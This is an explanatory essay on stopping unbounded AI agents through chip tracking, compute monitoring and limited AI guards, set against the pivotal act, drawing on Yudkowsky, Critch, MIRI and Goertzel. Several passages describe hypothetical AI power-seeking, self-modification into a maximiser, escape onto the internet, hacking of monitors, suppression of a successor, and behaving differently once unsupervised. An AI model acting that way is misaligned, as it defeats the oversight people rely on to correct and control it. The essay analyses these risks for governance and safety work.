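# Preventing unbounded AI agents through AI-assisted compute governance and monitoring instead of a pivotal act

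## What is an unbounded agent, and what would stopping one from being built involve?

An unbounded agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) that could always use more resources or control to further its goal, so it never has enough. Some researchers fear that one such agent, if capable enough, could endanger everyone. Prevention is the proposal to stop anyone from building one. Governments and companies would track the specialised chips that AI depends on, monitor large computing jobs and check that others follow the rules, with help from more limited AI systems. The best-known alternative is a pivotal act, a single decisive step that would use powerful AI to stop all other AI projects at once.

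### Goals with and without a point of "enough"

An agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected results, and its goal is whatever those choices serve. Decision theorists write a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility is a maximiser. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that future AI systems may not fit this picture well, but the picture makes the difference between bounded and unbounded goals precise.

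A goal is bounded if some attainable result counts as enough, and unbounded if a better result is always possible. "Make nine paperclips" is bounded, while "make as many paperclips as possible" is unbounded. A goal can be unbounded even if the agent's utility has an upper limit. For example, if an agent's utility from n paperclips is n/(n+1), it always stays below 1, but each extra paperclip still increases it.

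A reader's comment under Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives an example of how capping an agent's utility can change its choice. The agent can have nine paperclips for certain, or take a gamble that yields 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise nothing. If it values every paperclip equally, the gamble is worth 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, which is more than nine, so it takes the gamble even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing. If its utility is capped at nine, 10¹⁰¹ paperclips count for no more than nine would, so the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the agent declines it.

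The cap stops the agent from pursuing absurd long shots, but it does not make the agent safe. Suppose the capped agent has made its nine paperclips but, allowing for a faulty camera or a corrupted memory, puts the probability that all nine exist at 99.99%. If it assigns no value to having fewer than nine, its expected utility is 8.9991. It could raise that slightly by adding cameras, making spare paperclips, posting guards, and controlling anyone who might interfere. Nothing in its goal weighs against these steps, because the goal covers only paperclips, so a capped maximiser will go to any length for a tiny gain in certainty.

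The cap still provides some protection. Suppose the same agent finds a plan to seize control of its surroundings that would secure the nine paperclips, with a 99.9% chance of success and total loss if it fails. The plan's expected value is 8.991 paperclips, less than the agent already has, so the agent rejects it. An uncapped agent might accept a 1% chance of success if it stood to gain a planet's worth of paperclips. The cap's protection lasts only while takeover is riskier than doing nothing, so it weakens as the agent becomes more capable. A deadline also helps, because an agent that must deliver nine paperclips by one o'clock has no reason to keep checking afterward, though it may do a lot of damage before then.

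Another repair is to replace the maximiser with a satisficer, which Armstrong defines as an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a target. With a target of nine, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. This limits expected utility rather than the utility of each outcome, and the two limits give different results in the gamble above. The satisficer would accept the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance because its expected value of ten exceeds the target.

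Armstrong worries that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code could meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser for a goal never does worse by that goal, in expectation, than a satisficer in the same position (unless others punish it for being a maximiser). Another comment under the essay describes a case in which the satisficer can meet its target only this way. A game show contestant whose target is an expected nine paperclips faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she will be unable to refuse the nine, so before the toss her expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is short of the target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and her expectation would be exactly nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

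Armstrong concludes that satisficers may well be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to rule out such moves, which seems too strong as a general claim. The contestant could also reach nine by committing to a whole strategy in advance, without rewriting itself, and a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no need to change at all. But Armstrong does establish that the definition of a satisficer permits the dangerous option. A satisficer is indifferent among all the actions that clear its target, and building a separate machine that gathers resources without limit may be one of the simplest. That machine would carry on after the satisficer was satisfied. Whether a given satisficer is safe then depends on how it chooses among these actions, which the "good enough" criterion doesn't specify.

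### Three different limits

In this field, "bounded" can describe an AI's goal, as above. It can also describe the domain in which the AI may act, including the effects it may have there, or the AI's capability, meaning what it is able to do. These uses are easy to confuse.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a proposal by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, focuses on limiting an AI's domain and capabilities and leaves its goals aside. One of its examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them on cells. The assistant's domain is biochemical research, and a trustworthy outside party, either a person or a non-AI program, must assess every experiment before the assistant runs it. By design, the assistant should be poor at modelling human psychology and unable to copy itself to another computer. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of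 proteins, is already bounded in this sense, since it is very useful to biologists but can do little else.

In that proposal, "unbounded AI" means a system for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capability low enough to rule out catastrophe. This differs from an unbounded agent, which is defined by its goal. An extremely capable AI might have a modest goal, and a harmless program that endlessly pursues points in a video game has an unbounded one.

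Each limit also fails in its own way. A bounded goal fails if training produces a different goal from the one the designers intended, or through the hunt for certainty described above. A domain limit fails if the AI finds a way to act outside its domain. A capability limit fails if the AI develops the excluded ability anyway. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a reason to expect this: an AI can often derive a particular skill from more general ones. For example, a system that reasons about software well enough to repair it knows much of what it needs to break into it. Mateusz's evidence that skills can stay separate comes from models of early 2025, such as one that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Mateusz accepts that such gaps may close, and that designers would then have to create them deliberately.

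### Why one such agent might be enough

Most work on AI safety tries to make a particular system safe. Otto (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, argues that this cannot be sufficient. Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what people intend, and if one developer succeeds, the next may still fail or not try. On this view, people are safe only if nobody ever builds a powerful unaligned AI. To take invented figures, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. However many developers there are, each new one adds to the total risk, and safe systems don't reduce it unless they can stop an unsafe one.

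The usual argument that one of them is likely to build such an agent starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims within it: that power would serve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the support is for the first, which is the weakest. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might likewise refuse to sacrifice most of them for one.

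This is a good reply to the view that nearly every capable AI must become a tyrant. Thorstad supports it with a test on the language model GPT-4o, which he told to cure cancer as fast as possible and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it had the means to carry out such a plan. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but thinks that it often predicts little, since in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks the agent's options. It predicts more when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation that advocates of prevention have in mind.

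Even one AI system with an unbounded goal would be reason enough for prevention, even if most systems had no such goal. A developer could produce one by accident, or simply by giving a system a goal with no stopping point, such as "maximise our profits". Thorstad's argument bears more on whether prevention is worth the burden, since a worldwide system of controls is harder to justify if such agents are rare and easy to avoid.

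### Defend, remove rivals, or prevent

One response is to let the dangerous agent appear and defeat it with safe ones. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* finds it uncertain whether this would work. Defenders have to protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one. Under the essay's "single domain theorem", if attackers win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the defenders' success elsewhere does not help. That is close to true by definition, so what matters is whether such a domain exists. By the essay's own speculative estimates, attackers now have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, with no clear verdict on persuasion or physical defence. Defensive AI would also have to obey the law, whereas a rogue system could steal money and spread to any server it could break into. However, the defenders would have lawful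 access to funds, staff and help from the authorities. Some optimists also expect an early, well-behaved AI to build an industrial base so large that no later system could threaten it, though people would have to allow it to grow that large.

A second response is to remove all rivals in one move, as a pivotal act would. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a similar plan run by a state, in which the United States races ahead and uses its lead to impose control over AI development everywhere. They rate this plan as having a low risk of misuse by outsiders but high risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of permanent bad government.

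The remaining response is to stop anyone from building the agent. Barnett and Scher want governments to create an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand, and eventually to use it. They rate this path low on every risk except locking in a bad political order, which they rate as medium. These ratings come from two people who already favour a halt, and they concede that the plan would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. They also describe a coercive version, in which states hold back one another's projects by threatening sabotage. This version needs less cooperation, but they think it is much more likely to end in war.

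These responses can be combined. Otto's essay suggests that states might use aligned AI systems to help enforce limits on AI hardware, which would give regulation some of the force of a pivotal act while probably keeping it legal.

### Why control would start with chips

Preventing an AI from being built requires control over something needed to build it. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, computers pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until its outputs improve. This work is done by AI chips, most of which descend from graphics processors, which can perform many multiplications at once. Processing power used for AI is called compute.

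The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A leading chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second. Twenty thousand such chips running at full speed for ninety days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though in practice the total would be well below that. Half as many chips would reach the same total in twice the time, so a limit on the size of a training run differs from a limit on the size of a computer.

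Besides compute, AI development needs data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a working model) and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern, mostly for physical reasons. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power connection. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while it runs one user's job, nobody else can use that capacity. Algorithms have none of these properties, and once someone publishes one, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The United States government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Talent is even harder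 to measure, and free societies rightly limit how far a state may control what people think about and whom they work with.

Few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020 and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. They also report that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. These shares may have shifted since, but the barriers to entry change more slowly because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

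Controlling chips is most effective before and during training. It is less effective afterwards, because running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and someone can steal the weights by copying a file. Most data centres also run AI alongside ordinary computing such as weather forecasting. Even an inspector who has located every chip therefore needs the owner's records, or some other evidence, to identify a forbidden training run.

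## Why look for an alternative to a pivotal act?

Advocates of prevention and of a pivotal act both worry that one careful developer cannot make the world safe while others remain free to build an unbounded agent. They disagree about who should stop the others and how.

### What counts as a pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard definition of pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes anything that leaves the main danger in place, such as curing cancer, because the next AI project would be as likely to end in disaster as before. Arbital calls an event with an equally large negative effect an existential catastrophe. Researchers once called both kinds of event "pivotal", which left them without a clear word for the good ones. By late 2021 they had narrowed the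 term to good events that settle the outcome or drastically raise the chance of success.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't settle on its own whether prevention is one. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Red aces are good, black aces are disastrous, and the dealing continues until an ace or some other decisive card turns up. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither would slowing the dealing by 1%. Permanent prevention resembles a joker that keeps all aces from ever appearing, which Arbital says would matter enormously but would not necessarily be good. However, Arbital also lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

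Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should resist stretching its definition. The temptation to stretch it is strong because a long enough chain of effects can connect almost any project to the fate of the world. Someone with a grant for AI safety might study how robotic lorries cause unemployment, then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each link may be real, but each cause is one of many, so the lorries would have little effect on the race. Under the guarded definition, a researcher has to show that a project would have a large and fairly direct effect.

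People have stretched the term "pivotal act" beyond its original definition. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the Arbital entry dates from 2015, but the term spread only after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context. Some came to use it for anything that would delay dangerous AI by a few years or decades. A reply under that post points out that a delay can qualify if something makes use of it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan would secure a good outcome as long as humanity survives those six years. Otherwise, people must be able to extend the delay for as long as they need. Delaying AI through controls on chips likewise helps only if someone uses the extra time or can keep extending the delay.

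### The argument that nothing weaker will do

The main argument for a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build a dangerous AI. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so within two years of the first group that could destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five more.
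2. A developer that builds a safe AI therefore hasn't removed the danger. While there are still few such groups, it must use its AI to stop the rest.
3. Stopping them takes great power, because they will resist and are about as capable as the developer is.
4. An AI that is safe only because it is weak cannot supply this power. If some weak means were enough, people could use it now without waiting for AI.
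5. The developer therefore needs an AI that could kill everyone, and must design it so that it doesn't.

Yudkowsky concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that any AI capable of a pivotal act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. This is a problem because he also thinks that developers don't know how to make such an AI safe. They could train it only on tasks where failure is harmless, but a pivotal act, such as disabling every rival AI project in the world, would have to succeed on the first attempt because failure is fatal.

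His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn" (other writers say "melt") all GPUs, or graphics processors. He does not propose doing this, because the tiny machines that hunted down every GPU would have to operate in an extremely complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, so that anyone with an alignment method can ask whether it would work on an AI that strong. He says every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable political debate to discuss openly, but with this one he can at least say that he doesn't advocate it.

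Critics often miss the example's second purpose. A developer that has named a specific act needs to align its AI only well enough for that act, and does not have to give the AI control of the world and hope that it makes good decisions.

A pivotal act that literally melted the GPUs would not be enough. One participant in the debate asked what the developer would do next, since every government would regard it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. When told that the act would also have to prevent new GPUs, the participant answered that the developer would then have to become a world government. Otto likewise suspects in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that the AI would have to keep destroying hardware indefinitely.

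An engineer who joined the discussion doubted that even a superhuman AI could do this quickly. He compared it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which machines they were attacking, and by the estimate he cited they destroyed perhaps 10% of them. An attack on AI chips would have to reach nearly all of them, including unplugged spares in storage. If the AI relied on new machines such as microscopic robots, someone would have to order parts, wait 12 to 15 weeks for ordinary components, build a factory, and fix what went wrong, with competitors and governments watching. In his experience, finding the solution is less than 1% of the effort in such projects, so greater intelligence would save less time than people imagine. If he is right, the same delays would slow a hostile AI, so the danger is also less sudden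 than Yudkowsky believes.

The least secure part of Yudkowsky's argument is his claim that if a weak method were good enough, people could already use it. This assumes that a lack of intelligence holds them back. States could count chips and inspect data centres without an intellectual breakthrough, but they have not agreed to do so. The argument is strongest when a single developer faces rivals who resist. Stopping those rivals would take much less force if the governments with power over them consented. AI could also help with the volume of work. For instance, checking the records of every large data centre might take more inspectors than any agency could hire, but an AI that helped them might not need dangerous abilities.

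*AGI Ruin* leaves some room for this answer. Yudkowsky writes that restraint by powerful actors only postpones the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he treated such a halt as politically infeasible.

### Critch's objections

In two posts in 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had left MIRI for academia, made the best-known case against planning a pivotal act. The first post responds to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that powerful AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he thinks the world, rather than the first group, lets the other projects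 continue. He rejects the conclusion because the group does not have to act alone. Before it has an AI capable of such an attack, it will probably have other AIs that do surprising things, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had thought such things impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

More broadly, Critch argues that intending a pivotal act does damage years before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. As the laboratory grows, its staff will know one another less well and begin to suspect each other of disloyalty. If it obtains a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before rivals can respond, which is when a rash decision would do the most harm. Critch adds that a chief executive should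 be nervous about employing people who would break into other companies for the greater good, since they might do the same to their employer.

Rivals would also react, because they would learn of the plan from staff who change jobs. A company that learns a competitor may destroy its equipment has reason to fear for its employees' safety and to reach powerful AI first, perhaps to carry out its own pivotal act. Developers would then all work faster and less carefully. States have even more reason for alarm, because the plan involves crossing their borders and destroying property they protect. One commenter expected the nearest government to seize any laboratory that revealed such a capability.

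Critch thinks that humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware for emergencies, such as shutting down an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones to plan or hold it.

The second post, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes pivotal processes as an alternative. A pivotal process brings about a change as important as a pivotal act would, but through many steps taken by many people and institutions. His simplified example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own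 territories. Critch argues that the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical because it would not repeatedly raise fears that a group was planning to seize control. He concedes that it would require solving many coordination problems, and he does not predict success.

These objections are plausible, but they rest on reasoning about how organisations behave, not on evidence from a laboratory that had such a plan. Critch wrote that the successful companies of the time (he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) did not hold to the idea. Also, any company that might gain a decisive lead gives rivals a reason to race, whether or not it says it would use that lead for a pivotal act.

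### The replies, and the challenge to ban something easier

A commenter attributes one response under Critch's second post to Yudkowsky. The response asks who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to a country that refused, and whether the resulting authority would stay friendly to its citizens. Yudkowsky says he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. A plan can sound mild because it lacks detail, and nobody could judge whether Critch's plan was less frightening until he supplied the detail.

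One commenter observed that a device of this kind would in practice be close to a missile, so a false alarm would mean a missile launch, possibly into another country. Another argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to process many kinds of data and accept frequent updates, and that the AI could probably hack anything so complex. Both points apply to prevention in general. Monitoring that automatically triggers force is much more dangerous than monitoring that triggers an inspection, and whoever designs the monitoring must assume that someone will attack it.

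The best-known reply compares AI to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a germ more dangerous or contagious in order to study it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised the comparison as an objection to Critch's first post. He asked why demonstrations of AI would lead governments to act when the world had still not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be the harder case, since people already understand what a plague is and no huge industry profits from gain-of-function work. Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a challenge to get gain-of-function research banned before talking about the much harder case of AI.

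Critics of the comparison between pandemics and AI argued that governments respond to threats to themselves. A pandemic kills citizens but may leave the state relatively stronger, as COVID-19 arguably did, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would get that government's attention. Critics also argued that the United States had already cut China off from AI-training chips, a costly and disruptive policy with no equivalent in biology. They added that no one should draw a conclusion from a single analogy without looking for other cases, including those in which governments did act to reduce a risk.

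Events have since weakened the comparison a little. By early 2025, *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis described the new Trump administration as poised to ban the research by executive order. Political resistance can evidently give way faster than Wentworth's argument suggests. But this shift followed a pandemic, and an executive order binds only one country and lasts only until a president withdraws it. A ban on dangerous AI would have to come before a disaster, cover every country able to build such AI, and survive changes of government.

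Wentworth also complained that Critch had made the wrong comparison, because listing the harms of planning a unilateral act does not show that a collective one is the better aim. He wanted to compare how much each aim reduces the chance of extinction, and he thought a unilateral act was more likely to succeed by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for everyone's reaction. That is the right comparison, but he offered no estimate to support his answer. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical ability and political support, in which a group with unlimited amounts of either would need none of the other. Every realistic plan needs some of both, and prevention needs less technical ability from AI than a pivotal act does but far more political support.

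### When a halt would itself be pivotal

One participant in a later discussion argued that an agreement between states to stop dangerous AI development would itself be a pivotal act if the halt lasted long enough to matter, since the term does not require one party to act alone. He thought that conventional enforcement would probably fail too soon, and that limited AI systems could strengthen a moratorium by improving computer security and chip tracking. On this view, AI-assisted prevention is one kind of pivotal act.

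Some researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act" because it leads people to look for a single heroic deed, when complex systems rarely become safe that way. One of them gave the example of a nuclear power station, whose safety comes from many layers that each stop some failures from spreading. A defender of the term replied that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognize when they face an exception, and that no smooth process was leading from the world of 2022 to a good future.

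The earlier example of twenty developers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, shows that both positions are partly right. Controls that stop ten of them cut the total risk from 64% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and controls that stop eighteen cut it to about 10%. Partial measures therefore help a great deal. But if the last two developers each take the same risk every year, the total risk over ten years is again 64%. Layers of control can replace a pivotal act only if they eventually reach nearly everyone, or if people use the delay to make AI safe.

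If a successful halt and a pivotal act can have the same result, the difference between them is how people achieve it. Anyone proposing an alternative therefore has to answer four questions.

- **Who acts?** In the case that Critch fears, one laboratory acts for everyone. When many states and companies each control a part, coordination is slower, but each can refuse to go along with a mistake or an abuse.
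- **By what authority?** A laboratory that destroys its competitors' chips has none. Otto's essay describes a pivotal act by a state as an extreme and still illegal form of regulation, so being a government is not enough. The authority has to come from law, or from agreements that bind the parties because they accepted them.
- **How openly?** People can object to a rule that they know about in advance, and rivals have less reason to expect a sudden attack. A critic of the moratorium argument doubted that governments would pass this test if they used superhuman tools of enforcement, because these would take almost everyone else with influence by surprise.
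- **How reversibly?** A regulator can restore a licence and inspectors can leave, but nobody can unmelt a chip or easily recall microscopic machines. Even among pivotal acts, Arbital prefers the kind that prevents hostile superintelligence only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage.

The last two can conflict with the aim of stopping dangerous AI. Publishing every detail of a monitoring system would help people evade it, and a halt that any party can end at will gives little protection. A sensible design would publish the rules but keep some detection methods confidential, and would let the parties lift the halt only through an agreed procedure. All four are also matters of degree. In the coercive plan that Barnett and Scher describe, for example, states hold back one another's AI projects by sabotage. This involves more than one actor, but the targets have not consented and much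 of the work would be secret. A plan that did well on all four would still be worth little if it failed to stop the dangerous agent.

### How MIRI came to advocate a halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research, and its 2021 conversations and Yudkowsky's essay made the pivotal act a common topic. MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and described the change in a 2024 update, which set objectives in policy, communications and research. It expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. The policy objective was an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. The halt would last until humanity understood such systems far better, was justifiably confident in that understanding, and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

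MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and "relatively speaking" more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) for a very long time. The strategy update adds that it now seemed more possible for humanity to take on a huge project to end the period of acute risk. A pivotal act has the same purpose, so MIRI kept the goal and changed its view of who might achieve it. In a separate 2024 statement of its communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

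*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) made the proposal more concrete with an example of a treaty to halt dangerous advances. MIRI's *Summary* restated the case in May 2026. MIRI has also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017.

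An open agreement among states does much better on the four questions than a secret act by a laboratory. But it relies on a halt to progress everywhere, the exception that Yudkowsky had set aside in 2022. He suggested in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years, so the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI's greater hope for such an agreement is a political judgement by people who had come to expect the technical route to fail. It is some evidence that they found the pivotal act unpromising, but much weaker evidence that governments will agree to a halt or could enforce one.

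## Could a limited AI guard against dangerous AI without becoming dangerous itself?

A halt needs someone to enforce it. Since 2011, several researchers have suggested that AI could do much of the enforcement if some limit keeps the AI safe. They disagree about which limit to use and how much power the AI should have.

### An AI Nanny with the power to act

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would keep dangerous technology in check while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted and how to build it. He describes its intelligence as only somewhat above the human level, but also suggests that the gap might be like the one between people and apes, which is large for a limited system. The AI would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to robot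 factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings.

The AI Goertzel proposes would be limited by its goals. Programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly raising its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to prevent any technology that threatened its work, help to end disease and scarcity, and listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

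His argument for trying to build it has five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good future by itself.
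5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel considers the first four premises likely but not certain, and the fifth is a value judgement. He compares the Nanny to government, which he dislikes but thinks people need. The first premise concerns technology as a whole, so someone who only wants to stop very large training runs doesn't have to accept it.

The fourth premise is less plausible now than when Goertzel wrote. He conceded that it depended on the type of AI. He expected advanced AI to have explicitly written goals, like the experimental system OpenCog, so programmers could simply add "hand over power within 200 years" to the list. He thought the task might be harder if designers copied the human brain and only weakly understood how the result worked. Today's leading models resemble that harder case, even though they don't copy the brain, because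 developers shape their behaviour by training and cannot write a goal directly into the weights.

Goertzel also considers the objection that a Nanny would require a world government, and agrees that it "sort of" would. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He finds both conceivable. The first route would be a pivotal act of the kind Critch warned about.

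Goertzel is less convincing on whether the Nanny would seek power. He replies to an early version of the argument from instrumental convergence, made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that it applies mainly to an AI competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But the Nanny's goals include staying more powerful than everyone else for 200 years, which gives it a reason to seek power even without rivals. Like the agent that had made nine paperclips and could always become slightly more certain of them, a Nanny that must prevent threats can always improve its chances a little by watching more and permitting less. The main restraint is its inhibition against unpopular actions, but the Nanny itself would judge what people would oppose.

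The handover is also a problem because a more intelligent AI is the sort of technology that could threaten the Nanny's work. Until the Nanny hands over power, it therefore has a reason to suppress its successor. Goertzel accepts that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded. He would want people to gain experience with it before giving it much power, and he asks critics to compare it with the alternatives rather than with perfect safety.

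### The dilemma of the strong guard

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the fourth premise fails, and the Nanny can't give people more time for alignment research because they would have to finish most of that research before building it.

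They may overstate the overlap. The Nanny would not need to know what the best possible future looks like. It also would not redesign itself repeatedly, so nobody would have to show that its goals could survive repeated redesign, a problem Goertzel regards as harder. But the Nanny would still have to interpret vague human wishes and accept correction from people less intelligent than itself, which are some of the most difficult parts.

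Testing the Nanny first would help only up to a point. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, describes a "King Lear problem", named after the king who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him. An AI's behavior while people have power over it may not predict its behavior once it has power over them. A Nanny that had passed every laboratory test would still face a new situation when it took control of the robots.

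How strong a guard AI must be depends on when it acts. A guard that has to defeat a finished superintelligence may need to be one itself, and the stronger it is, the more its own safety matters. Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act has the same structure. A guard that acts earlier, for example by noticing that a company is assembling 20,000 chips, only has to be good at finding what people are trying to hide.

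### Replacing general intelligence with data

In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a Narrow AI Nanny, which would have no general intelligence. They argued that stopping others from building dangerous AI requires powerful AI, but that nobody should build general AI because nobody knows how to make it safe. The Nanny would therefore get its power from access to huge amounts of data and other resources, rather than from an ability to solve any kind of problem.

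Such an "AI police" would resemble the data systems of an intelligence agency. It would identify every laboratory and researcher able to do forbidden work, operate monitoring tools inside those laboratories, and look for early signs of danger. Turchin and Denkenberger pointed to New Orleans, where police had used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely. The worldwide system would differ mainly in having no blind spots.

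Since no one has the authority to install this everywhere, the plan is for a nuclear power, most probably the United States or China, to take over the world. Its secret service would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage, for instance by locating all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and discovering the codes to disable them. After the takeover, the state would set up the AI police and then either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along some safe path.

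The state would also have to know that it was ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger thought intelligence work was unusually good for this, and gave the example of the machines that broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Allies could read German messages, which suggested that Germany had no similar machines, because it would probably have switched to stronger codes if it had. Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger expected any decisive advantage to last no more than a year.

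Turchin and Denkenberger presented the plan as what a coldly rational state might do, not as a recommendation. They warned that it could be immoral and would mean starting a war against the whole world. They preferred a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but thought it would also need AI police.

A system like this is less likely than Goertzel's Nanny to develop aims of its own, but its owners could use it for theirs. Turchin and Denkenberger feared that a state might overestimate its lead and cause a world war, or win and become totalitarian. Corrupt officials might use the system for private profit, and highly centralised systems often fail to monitor the people at their centre. People would have to trust one country's secret service, which nobody could check, instead of a superhuman AI.

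The proposal also assumed that narrow AI would keep advancing while general AI lagged behind, but the most capable systems of 2026 are general-purpose models. A secret service that wanted the best analysis would be tempted to use one, and the AI guarding against dangerous AI could then be dangerous itself.

### Many services and a prepared world

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI can consist of many services, each of which performs a task within fixed limits of time and resources. This approach does not rely on a single guard AI. A superhuman translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still only translate a text and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could do anything a general AI could, without any one of them needing a goal for the world as a whole.

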